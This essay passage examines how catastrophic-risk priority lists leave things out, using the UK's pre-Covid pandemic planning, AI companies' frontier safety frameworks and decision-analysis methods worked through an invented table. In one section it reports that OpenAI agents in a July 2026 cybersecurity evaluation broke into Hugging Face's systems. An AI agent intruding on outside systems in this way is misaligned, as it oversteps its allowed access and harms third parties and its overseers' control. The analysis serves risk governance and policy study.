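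AI received the most attention, with climate change a close second. Pandemics also had a cluster, but most of the other clusters covered topics not tied to a single hazard, including governance, risk management, how people reason about risk, and resilience and food security. The charge that researchers think only in terms of separate hazards therefore seems too broad, at least for recent work. Still, the cluster on resilience and food security began only in 2015, and Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors writes most of it.

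Nuclear war had no cluster of its own, although researchers have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. Most nuclear research isn't connected to this literature through shared references, and many nuclear specialists may use other terms. The missing cluster therefore shows that the two groups of researchers are separate, not that nuclear war is neglected. A funder who measured neglect by counting papers in these clusters would seriously overestimate it for nuclear war.

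The review gives some support to the concern about whose values count. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications, and about 75% of authors were men. These figures make it more likely that some concerns common elsewhere are missing, though they don't show what the authors believe.

### The cost of a fuller framework

Every framework leaves something out, and adding what is missing takes work. A list of 12 hazards needs 12 probabilities, or 36 if three layers of defence are estimated separately for each hazard. The 12 hazards also form 66 pairs that might interact. A classification by Shahar Avin and colleagues, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss, lists 45 critical systems that a disaster might affect. Checking 12 hazards against all of them would take 540 judgements, most based on very little evidence. Cremer and Kemp themselves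 accept that any approach will struggle to be both comprehensive and practical.

More detail can also add error. If the estimates for prevention, response and resilience are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. Dividing a risk into parts improves the estimate only when analysts know much more about the parts than about the whole. That is plausible for an asteroid strike, because astronomers can estimate the first step well, but much less plausible for an AI takeover.

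Critics can show that a hazard list is incomplete without showing that it led anyone to choose the wrong project. To show that it did, they need at least a rough estimate of how much the missing factor matters, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Cremer and Kemp provide one for their main objections. Their arguments are still good reasons to look for projects that a hazard list makes easy to miss.

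One compromise is to keep the list and add a few entries for work that helps against many hazards, such as emergency food or preventing war between major powers. Adding two such entries would require only a few more estimates. Because these entries overlap with the hazards, an analyst couldn't just add their scores to the rest. She would have to estimate the total risk with and without each project, and compare the differences.

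## Two official priority lists and what they missed

Critics of hazard lists can rarely point to an event that tested one, but Covid-19 tested the British government's list. The records are unusually good because a public inquiry could demand documents and testimony. In *Module 1 report*, the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2024), concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

### Two diseases in the national risk assessment

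The government's main list of dangers to the country is now called the National Security Risk Assessment. Before Covid-19, the officials who compiled it grouped similar risks and described each group with one "reasonable worst-case scenario", meant to be challenging but plausible. They had two scenarios for human infectious disease.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: other casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: other casualties |
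|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Neither scenario described a non-influenza pandemic. Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. An expert committee had advised in 2013 that a new disease on this scale was likely, but that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. Despite this uncertainty, the health department used the SARS outbreak as its only model and produced a planning figure of about 200 deaths.

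The list had two main tests for including a scenario. It had to be likely enough, and it had to represent the consequences of similar risks. In 2014 and 2016, the first test excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. A coronavirus pandemic would have passed easily. If a dangerous new coronavirus appears once a decade, as SARS and then MERS (in 2012) suggested, and one in a hundred causes a pandemic, the chance over five years is about 1 in 200, a hundred times the threshold. A coronavirus pandemic was left out because of the second test, since officials assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic.

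The influenza scenario was severe enough. According to official figures, about 226,000 UK deaths had involved Covid-19 by June 2023, far below the 820,000 assumed in the scenario. Lockdowns and vaccines kept the total down, but even without them it would probably have stayed below that number. If Covid-19 had infected 80% of the population and killed 0.67–1.18% of those infected (Hallett's range), roughly 360,000 to 630,000 people would have died. Better estimates of influenza deaths would therefore not have exposed the problem.

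The two scenarios also treated countermeasures differently. The influenza figures were based on the assumption that nothing would be done to slow the disease, and the 2019 figures for other new diseases on the assumption that contact tracing would stop the outbreak. Neither scenario required planners to consider a disease that had spread too widely for the existing contact tracers to handle but that many more tracers could still slow.

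### The measures nobody prepared

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die, which means up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The strategy described containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible, so the government planned mainly to cope with the deaths, including as many as 315,000 in the first 15 weeks.

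This left large gaps.

- Testing and contact tracing could handle a few hundred cases at most. England's specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases routinely had eight beds between them.
- No system existed for quarantining large numbers of people. The health department had started to study how East Asian countries did this, but put the work on hold to save staff time.
- Officials had no framework for weighing the costs and benefits of different border controls.
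- Nobody had decided when a lockdown would be justified or estimated its side effects. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and the Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic.
- Planners paid little attention to people who were vulnerable because of poverty or poor housing. Two experts on health inequality examined material from 12 preparedness exercises and found no mention of vulnerable people's particular needs.

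The first three items were missing measures. The lockdown's side effects were a missing causal path, since the response to a disease can itself do serious harm. The last item was a missing affected group.

Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that the belief that a pandemic couldn't be stopped was a much bigger error than the focus on influenza. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, though he had also been responsible for the strategy for 18 months. Still, he has a point, because if officials had added a coronavirus pandemic to the list while believing containment was hopeless, they would probably have planned for more deaths rather than more tests. But the separate programme for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases already used testing, tracing and isolation. If the list had included a large outbreak of such a disease, someone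 might have asked how to expand those measures.

Even influenza, the risk at the top of the list, got less preparation than its ranking implied, a problem that a complete list would not have fixed. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. It showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, work on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons was still incomplete. The board responsible for this work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials were moving staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

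### What people could have known before 2020

Several witnesses and government departments called Covid-19 a "black swan", meaning a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this, though she agrees with two of her expert witnesses that nobody could expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on such a scale. One of the two, Jimmy Whitworth, also said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. But he said this in 2023, with hindsight, so documents and events from before the pandemic are better evidence.

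| Fault | Evidence from before the pandemic | Could officials have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| No pandemic-scale scenario except influenza | SARS and MERS had shown that new coronaviruses could spread between people and kill | Yes |
| Treating a worst case as a forecast | Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response warned about this | Yes |
| Too little thought about prevention | Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, raised it in 2013 and 2014 | Yes |
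| No plan for mass quarantine | A 2016 exercise on MERS called for a study of quarantine and self-isolation | Yes |
| Ignoring how one risk can trigger another | Walport's successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote to officials about it in July 2019 | Yes, but with little time to act |
| No plan for a national lockdown | In 2017 ministers asked officials to consider "more radical measures" to control transmission | Partly |

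George Osborne, a former chancellor, said he knew of no Western treasury that had planned for a population to stay at home for months. If he was right, Britain's failure to plan for lockdown was common.

A list of ignored warnings can also be misleading. The inquiry team collected more than 18,000 relevant documents, enough that investigators could probably find a warning about almost any disaster that happened. Officials also receive warnings about disasters that never come. A more revealing question is which warnings they could easily have acted on. The MERS exercise, called Alice, produced 12 actions, one of which was to write a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled its own outbreak in 2015. That might have taken one person a few weeks. The department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the paper.

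South Korea and Taiwan show what governments could do with knowledge available before 2020. After a serious MERS outbreak, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan, which had had a serious SARS outbreak, also scaled up testing fast in 2020 and quarantined people who might have been exposed. Britain had only one confirmed SARS case and a mild swine flu outbreak in 2009, which makes its complacency easier to understand but doesn't explain why its officials failed to study what the other countries had learned.

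Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. That is a fair objection to a long list of scenarios, but a third scenario, for a non-influenza pandemic, would have filled the largest gap.

### The recommendations and the reply

Hallett made ten recommendations. She wants officials to assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk and to consider how to prevent it, how it might combine with other risks, whom it would hurt most and what the country could realistically do about it. She also recommends a single UK-wide strategy for the largest emergencies, reassessed at least every three years, and a pandemic exercise at least as often. She wants outside "red teams" to challenge the plans.

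She would also give less weight to likelihood when deciding what to prepare for. Officials can't estimate the chance of rare disasters well, and they can use a low estimate as an excuse for doing nothing. But if they ignored likelihood altogether, they would have no reason to prepare for a pandemic before an equally deadly event that is a thousand times less probable. In the British case, the scenario was missing less because of likelihood than because of the assumption that one disease could represent the others.

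The UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with the recommendations but kept more of the old system than Hallett wanted. It agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario alone, and its guidance requires departments to consider several. It still regards a reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for building general capabilities. It also still has one department lead on each risk, which Hallett wanted to abolish for the largest emergencies, though the Cabinet Office now has a bigger role. All four governments in the UK rejected a single strategy as unwieldy and a poor fit with devolution.

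Some of the changes could help with dangers that nobody has named. The health department is preparing a response plan for respiratory diseases, followed by plans for diseases that spread by mouth, through blood and sex, by contact, or through carriers such as insects. Dividing diseases by how they spread leaves fewer gaps than dividing them into influenza and everything else, because planners can prepare for a route of transmission before they know which pathogen will spread that way. The UK Government also promised to pilot, by 2026, a form of risk assessment based on how prepared the country is instead of how likely each risk is. It might have exposed the weakness in the influenza plans, since influenza was already at the top of the list.

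### A high score for preparedness

In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks. It ranked the United States first and the UK second. Hallett says the ranking might have reassured British ministers, but that the country was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy.

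Two countries are too few to test an index, but *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177. It found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other tended to have fewer infections. Trust is a plausible omitted criterion because testing and isolation depend on people's willingness to cooperate, though the correlation doesn't prove that trust reduced infections.

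Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2023 study. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted for age. Both choices matter because countries with high scores tend to have older populations and to count their dead more completely, which makes their official Covid-19 figures look worse. Measured this way, countries with higher scores did better on average, although the United States still did much worse than its score suggested.

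The two studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes, and each choice has some merit. Age adjustment isn't the only issue, since the first group also adjusted for age when it compared death rates among infected people. Counting excess deaths avoids the problem of missed Covid-19 diagnoses, but the total also reflects deaths that the response caused or prevented. Both results are compatible with an index that measures useful resources but is a poor guide to whether leaders will use them in time. A minister who wants to know what is missing from a particular plan would learn more from an exercise like Cygnus than from the country's place in the ranking.

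### A place for the unknown

The World Health Organization (WHO) took a different approach. In 2017 and 2018 it reviewed which diseases most urgently needed research, leaving out well-known ones that already had vaccines, such as influenza. The 2017 list included SARS and MERS. In 2018 the WHO added "Disease X", a placeholder for a serious infection that nobody yet knows about. Covid-19 was a Disease X when it appeared, but it was also closely related to SARS and MERS, which were already on the list.

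Disease X is a catch-all category. Nobody can develop a vaccine for an unknown virus, but researchers can make preparations that would help against many viruses. One example is a "hibernated" study, which scientists prepare in advance and start when an outbreak begins. Between 2009 and January 2020, Britain's health department committed only about £3.8 million to nine contracts for such studies on pandemics. Hallett puts total government spending on Covid-19 at more than £376 billion, roughly 100,000 times as much. Better preparation would have prevented only part of that cost, but preventing even a tiny fraction of it would have paid for the studies.

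Vallance told the inquiry that governments can't keep a specific response ready for every possibility but can build general capabilities. Laboratories that can expand quickly are useful against more threats than a plan that consists mainly of influenza drugs, because they can help with influenza, a coronavirus or something new.

The WHO's entry didn't make Britain prepare for a new disease, however. It was on a list for setting research priorities, and no British planner had to respond to it. An entry for the unknown is more likely to change decisions if it comes with a budget and somebody has to report on what the money bought.

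### Five tests for AI risks

AI companies also keep short lists of dangers. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to handle catastrophic risks from their most capable models. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 edition, a risk must pass five tests to be among those OpenAI tracks most closely.

- Plausible: there is a believable way for the AI capability to cause severe harm.
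- Measurable: testers can evaluate whether a model has the capability.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: AI would make possible something that people could not already do with existing tools.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm would arrive at once, or nobody could repair it.

The three risks that passed were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared them with the 24 categories of the MIT repository used in the Delphi study and found that 21 fall outside OpenAI's priorities for evaluation. OpenAI asks for some research on three of those 21 (misalignment, lack of robustness and competitive dynamics) and leaves the other 18 to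 its own discretion. Even the included categories have gaps. For example, the framework doesn't call for tests of whether a model could help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high explosives.

The figure of 21 out of 24 may overstate the omission, since it depends on how the repository divides up the risks. OpenAI at least partly evaluates two of the three risks that ranked highest in the Delphi study. The third, power centralisation, is among the 18, and a funder can learn more from that absence than from the total.

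OpenAI defends its narrow list by saying that the framework covers new risks of severe harm and is only one part of its "safety stack". Other policies can deal with toxic content or privacy, for example. This is reasonable as long as somebody actually handles the rest.

Requiring a risk to pass all five tests can exclude serious risks by mistake. If each test wrongly rejected one serious risk in ten, and the errors were independent, only 59% of serious risks would pass all five (0.9⁵). The measurability test is probably the hardest one for slow or political dangers to pass. A gradual and permanent loss of human control would count as irremediable, but nobody has a good way to test how much one model contributes to it. A company could sensibly decline to set a numerical threshold for such a risk and still pay people to study it, as OpenAI does for misalignment.

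### Explaining what was left out

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. One criterion was whether the company justified excluding particular risks, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on it.

OpenAI and Meta both publish tests for including a risk, but neither explains which test the excluded risks fail. OpenAI once rated its o1 model as having a "medium" capability to cause severe harm through persuasion, and released it. Persuasion is not among the three risks the company tracked under the April 2025 edition. There may be a good reason, but readers can't tell from the five tests whether persuasion was excluded because it was hard to measure, too mild or not new. Someone who wanted it back on the list would need different evidence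 in each case.

The Canadian company Cohere was more direct. It excluded nuclear and radiological risks, along with AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, saying that studies of these dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Its score of no more than 10% seems harsh, because Cohere at least named what it left out and gave a reason. But the reason is weak, since immature research means that nobody knows how large a risk is, not that the risk is small. British officials made a similar mistake when their advisers could not estimate how bad a new disease might be.

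No company had anything like Disease X, and all twelve scored between 0 and 10% for having a process to find previously unidentified kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming (asking people to attack a model or make it misbehave) might reveal new kinds, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks".

These scores measure only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company with good private research and a vague document would score badly. The criteria also come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. That may excuse some low marks on measuring risk, but it is a weaker excuse for not explaining an exclusion, since an explanation takes only a paragraph.

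### An incident in a listed category

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cybersecurity had been one of OpenAI's three tracked risks since at least April 2025, so a missing category doesn't explain the incident.

A priority list can include a category of risk and still miss one of the ways the harm could happen. Cybersecurity tests usually assess whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, but here the agents did the damage during the test. Good rules can also fail because nobody follows them. Coggins and colleagues had pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive could reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject only to oversight by a board committee that he helped lead. This is a weakness in the rules, but it has not been shown to have contributed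 to the break-in. Adding more categories to the list would have done little to prevent the break-in. A revision aimed at this kind of failure would have to cover harm during testing and specify who can stop a test.

The two assessments of OpenAI's framework came out before the incident, so hindsight can't have influenced them. Their complaints about missing categories did not predict the incident, but Stelling and colleagues came closer when they found that companies' measures against losing control of their own systems were "vastly underdeveloped". They also found that most frameworks offered research directions where they should have described safeguards.

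## Testing a ranking against uncertain numbers

A list can cover every danger and still lead to a bad choice because some of its numbers are wrong. Analysts can test for this in several ways, which are easiest to compare on one small example. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Extinction (weight 50%) | Lives (30%) | Safety (20%) | Weighted total | Value if powerful AI comes soon | Value if pathogens become easy to make | Value if major powers go to war |
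|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Nuclear diplomacy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Emergency food | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5.4 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

A committee has scored four solution areas from 0 to 10 on how much they would reduce the risk of extinction, how many lives they would save in smaller disasters, and how unlikely the work is to do harm. People might want each of these for its own sake, so a weighted sum is reasonable here.

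The last three columns instead give the units of good that each area would do with the whole budget in each of three possible futures. For simplicity, good is assumed to be proportional to spending, which leaves out diminishing returns.

### Changing one number at a time

Pandemic preparedness leads AI safety by 0.4 points. In a sensitivity analysis, the committee changes one input, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the order changes. A threshold analysis finds the input value at which the order changes.

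| Input | Value now | AI safety takes the lead at |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on extinction | 50% | 56% |
| AI safety's extinction score | 9 | 9.8 |
| AI safety's lives score | 3 | 4.3 |
| AI safety's safety score | 4 | 6 |
| Pandemic preparedness's extinction score | 6 | 5.2 |
| Pandemic preparedness's lives score | 8 | 6.7 |
| Pandemic preparedness's safety score | 6 | 4 |

If the other two weights stay in the ratio 3 to 2, pandemic preparedness comes first whenever the weight on extinction is between 17% and 56%. The committee therefore doesn't need to agree on an exact weight, as long as every member's figure is in that range. Below 17%, emergency food comes first.

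Thresholds can also show that some scores aren't worth debating. Even if nuclear diplomacy scored a perfect 10 for lives, its overall score would be 6.5, still behind pandemic preparedness, so the committee doesn't need to discuss the lives score if it only wants to know which area comes first.

Several small errors can together change the order even when none would alone. If pandemic preparedness's extinction score is half a point too high and AI safety's is half a point too low, AI safety leads by 0.1, though neither error is large enough to change the order by itself. Checking inputs one by one after choosing a favourite therefore isn't enough. The table's 12 scores and three weights make 105 pairs, and a real exercise may have hundreds of inputs.

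### Drawing the weights and scores at random

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) varies many inputs at once. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (*SMAA*, 1998) designed it for groups whose members can't or won't say how much weight each criterion should get. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random and ranks the options under each set. An option's "acceptability index" is the share of sets in which it comes first. The computer can also draw uncertain scores at random.

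A full run draws weights and scores together, but drawing them separately shows which uncertainty matters more. In the table below, the columns on weights use the scores as given. The last column keeps the committee's weights and adds an independent random error, typically one point, to every score. The percentages are rounded.

| | First, all weights equally likely | Last, all weights equally likely | First, if extinction matters most and safety least | First, with uncertain scores |
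|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 22% | 47% | 52% | 30% |
| Pandemic preparedness | 41% | 0% | 48% | 65% |
| Nuclear diplomacy | 0% | 37% | 0% | 1% |
| Emergency food | 37% | 17% | 0% | 4% |

The committee placed emergency food third, well behind the leaders, yet it comes first in 37% of the random draws. This happens because the committee gave safety only 20% of the weight, while each criterion gets a third on average when all weights are equally likely. Treating all weights as equally likely is therefore not neutral, and the result also depends on how the criteria are divided. Splitting safety into two criteria would raise its average share to half.

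People who agree only on the order of the criteria can already rule out emergency food as the top priority. AI safety and pandemic preparedness come out almost level, so the choice between them depends on how much more extinction matters than the other criteria.

*SMAA-2* extends the method by counting how often each option gets each rank. AI safety often comes first but comes last even more often, while nuclear diplomacy never ranks above third. Someone who looked only at average ranks could miss that AI safety is the best choice for many people and the worst for many others.

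For each area, the method also gives the typical weights of someone who would rank it first. For AI safety, these are about 68% for extinction, 13% for lives and 19% for safety. For pandemic preparedness they are 30%, 52% and 18%, and for emergency food 16%, 25% and 58%. A committee member can compare these profiles with her own views instead of having to come up with weights herself. The "confidence factor" is the chance that an area comes first for someone with its typical weights, allowing for errors in the scores. It is between 83% and 86% for all three areas, so the main disagreement in this example is about values.

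Regulators face similar choices when they weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* reports tests of the method on three drugs, including the blood thinner warfarin. It describes the results as simple to interpret but the calculations as more demanding. The larger danger is that people will read a 41% acceptability index as a 41% chance that pandemic preparedness is the best area, when the index is only the share of possible weights that favour that area.

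### Which areas belong in every good set

If the committee wants to fund two areas instead of one, it can use robust portfolio modelling, which compares whole sets of projects without requiring exact weights. Liesiö, Mild and Salo developed the method for cases where complete information is hard to get (*Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, 2007).

Suppose the four areas cost the same, the budget covers two, and the committee agrees only that extinction matters at least as much as lives, and lives at least as much as safety. All weights that fit this ordering are blends of three extreme cases: all the weight on extinction, half each on extinction and lives, or a third on each criterion. A pair of areas that scores higher than another pair in all three cases therefore scores higher under every blend.

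| Set of two areas | Extinction only | Extinction and lives equal | All three equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and pandemics | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Pandemics and food | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Pandemics and nuclear | 11 | 12 | 11.7 |
| AI safety and food | 12 | 11 | 11.7 |
| AI safety and nuclear | 14 | 11 | 10.3 |
| Nuclear and food | 8 | 10 | 11.3 |

The set of AI safety and pandemic preparedness beats each of the last four sets in every column, so it "dominates" them. Only the set of pandemic preparedness and emergency food can beat it, when the three weights are nearly equal. Pandemic preparedness is in both of these undominated sets, which makes it a "core" project. Nuclear diplomacy is in neither, so it is "exterior". AI safety and emergency food are each in one, so they are "borderline", with a core index of 50%.

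The committee can approve pandemic preparedness at once and discuss only the other place. It doesn't have to agree on exact weights to fill that place either. If it agrees that extinction should get more than 43% of the total weight, AI safety beats emergency food under every remaining set of weights.

The method also accepts ranges for scores. If one of nuclear diplomacy's scores might be two points too low, the set that pairs it with pandemics is no longer dominated, and nuclear diplomacy becomes borderline. So a committee that makes its ranges too narrow will reject projects with more confidence than it should.

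You can list the sets by hand for four areas, but 30 projects can form over a billion sets. *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation* (Liesiö, 2008) explains that comparing every pair of sets becomes impractical with about 30 projects, so the published method uses a faster algorithm. A telecommunications company used the method to choose products. Staff rated each product's expected profit, market risk and technology risk by email, then settled the final list at a workshop where they could see the core indexes. The Finnish Road Administration used the method to plan bridge maintenance.

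### Many futures, and the regret of each choice

The tests so far use scores that are meant to hold in any future. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, assumes that nobody can predict which future will come. The idea grew out of an argument over computer models of war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to forecast the coming fight, but the modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight rather than prediction. Robust decision making also uses models for insight, running a model many times to find the conditions in which a plan fails.

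Analysts start with the goals, the available actions, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, then use a search program to describe the futures in which the preferred plan fails. They revise that plan to deal with those failures and test it again.

They often measure failure by regret, the difference between what a plan achieves and what the best available plan would have achieved in the same future. Regret works the same way in the invented table, which has only three futures.

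| | Regret if AI comes soon | Regret if pathogens are easy to make | Regret if there is a major war | Largest regret | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 43.3 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 70 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 46.7 |
| Nuclear diplomacy | 80 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 36.7 |
| Emergency food | 90 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 36.7 |

If the three futures are equally likely, pandemic preparedness has the highest expected value, which is the average in the last column. The minimax regret rule uses no probabilities and selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is AI safety.

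The option with the highest expected value fails badly in one of the three futures, the one where powerful AI comes soon. Even if the committee can't estimate the probability of that future, it can calculate how high the probability must be to change the choice. If the other two futures stay equally likely, AI safety has the higher expected value once the probability of early AI exceeds 36%. If committee members' estimates range from 10% to 60%, their disagreement affects the choice.

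A mixed plan can have a lower maximum regret than any single area. If the committee gives 45% of the budget to AI safety, 30% to pandemic preparedness and 25% to nuclear diplomacy, the largest regret falls to 42, but the average value also falls, from 46.7 to 42.7. Nuclear diplomacy was in no undominated set under the earlier test, but it helps here because it does the most good in the future where the others do little.

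Minimax regret can go wrong when the stakes differ greatly between futures, as they do in existential-risk work. If the values for early AI were a thousand times larger, the rule would favour AI safety even if early AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Expected value would take that probability into account, if someone could estimate it.

Analysts who use robust decision making therefore often prefer a plan that does acceptably well in as many futures as possible. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine the difficulty that counting futures looks very much like giving each one a probability, which the method was supposed to avoid. Suppose a regret of 50 or less is acceptable in the example. Pandemic preparedness then passes in two futures out of three and AI safety in one. If somebody splits early AI into two futures with the same values, one where companies build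 it and one where governments do, both areas pass in two out of four.

Mogensen and Thorstad think the difficulty may be answerable. They also ask why anyone should settle for an "acceptable" option instead of looking for the best robust one, and suggest a defence based on approval voting, in which voters can approve as many candidates as they like. Each future would count as a voter, and the option with the most approvals would win. This makes the rule easier to defend, but the analysts still choose which futures to include.

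### A climate study, and the gap for existential risk

In one early application, David Robalino and Robert Lempert (2000) compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-emission technology. Their model simulated energy users who choose technologies and learn from each other's experience. They kept its 30 uncertain inputs within plausible ranges and required the model to reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. A search program then picked 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible.

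As Mogensen and Thorstad describe the results, taxes and subsidies together could do better than taxes alone when energy users had different preferences and either the technology got cheaper as more people adopted it or users could learn by trying it. The combination was also better when great damage from climate change and departures from standard economic assumptions about learning and costs were each at least moderately likely. A government could use that result without settling on an exact probability for either.

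Applications to existential risk itself are hard to find. Mogensen and Thorstad begin with threats such as nuclear weapons and AI, but their worked example is this climate study. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, based on a talk at a 2022 effective altruism conference in Berlin, introduced the tools to policy researchers. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) explains why tools like these are needed. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when analysts can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence. They often can't for runaway AI or climate tipping points, and leaving such outcomes out could seriously skew the result.

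The lack of applications probably also has a practical cause. Robalino and Lempert had decades of energy data to rule out absurd futures. A model of AI takeover has no comparable record, so most of its futures would depend on what its builders found plausible. It could still help a funder find the assumptions a plan depends on, but the number of futures in which the plan worked would mean very little.

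### Why the winner tends to disappoint

When a funder picks the area with the highest score, that score is probably too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. It happens even when each estimate is right on average, because an area is more likely to come first if its score is an overestimate.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, comparing the chosen area with the one that is truly best. The chosen area's estimate is at least as high, because the funder picked the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. So its error, the estimate minus the true value, is at least as large as the best area's error. The best area's error averages zero, so the chosen area's error averages zero or more.

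The effect grows with the number of candidates. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, Smith and Winkler calculate that the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 times the typical error with two candidates, 1.03 times with four and 1.54 times with ten. In the invented table, an error of one point on each score gives each weighted total a typical error of about 0.62. If the four areas were equally good, the winner's total would be about 0.63 too high on average, which is more than pandemic preparedness's lead.

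Real differences between candidates reduce the expected disappointment, though less than the original paper reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in that paper's simulation. For three candidates whose true values are one typical error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 of a typical error, not 0.22, and the funder picks the best candidate 73% of the time.

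The effect is also smaller when the estimates share some of their errors, because a shared error doesn't help one area beat another.

The same bias affects evaluations that use large amounts of data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that a popular approach, estimating a policy's benefits from a model fitted to data, is known to produce overly optimistic results. Their case study is refugee matching.

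Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected before seeing the score. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted score is

adjusted score = *m* + (score − *m*) × *t*² / (*t*² + *e*²)

where *m* is the prior mean, *t* is the prior standard deviation (how much true values typically vary around that mean) and *e* is the typical error of the score. The less reliable a score is, the closer it moves to the prior mean.

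Suppose the prior mean is 5 and the prior standard deviation is 1. A speculative area scores 9 with an error of 1.5, and a well-studied one scores 7 with an error of 0.25. The speculative area's score keeps 31% of its distance from the mean and shrinks to 6.2. The well-studied area's score keeps 94% and shrinks to 6.9, so that area now ranks first.

With the same prior, the four totals in the invented table become 6.2 for pandemic preparedness, 5.9 for AI safety, 5.3 for emergency food and 5.0 for nuclear diplomacy. The order doesn't change, because equal errors shrink all the totals by the same proportion. If AI safety's total had an error of 1.5 instead of 0.62, it would fall to 5.4, barely ahead of emergency food. If pandemic preparedness had the larger error instead, it would fall to 5.5, behind AI safety.

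Ben-Haim objects that analysts need a source for the prior. In the example with scores of 9 and 7, raising the prior standard deviation from 1 to 3 gives 8.2 and 7.0, so the speculative area leads again. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) also warns that results depend on the prior, and arguably depend on it more when somebody has already selected the winners.

One way to help estimate the prior is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole group of scores. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on statistics, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper published a year later. The method works best with many comparable candidates. Charity Entrepreneurship's 150 ideas might be enough, but four solution areas are too few to show how much true values vary.

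Ben-Haim also describes a method that needs no prior. The funder sets the lowest value she would accept, then calculates how many typical errors would bring each score down to that minimum. If she needs at least 6, the speculative area has room for two typical errors (3/1.5) and the well-studied one for four (1/0.25). If she needs at least 8, only the speculative area scores high enough. The order changes at a minimum of 6.6, so the ranking depends on her choice of minimum, which is debatable, as a prior would be. She may find the minimum easier to defend if, for example, another funder already offers a reliable project worth 6.

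### Which uncertainty to resolve first

A study is worth paying for only if its result might change the choice. Liesiö makes this point about robust portfolios, where narrowing the ranges for core or exterior projects doesn't reduce the number of undominated sets. Further research should therefore concentrate on the borderline projects, which in the invented table are AI safety and emergency food.

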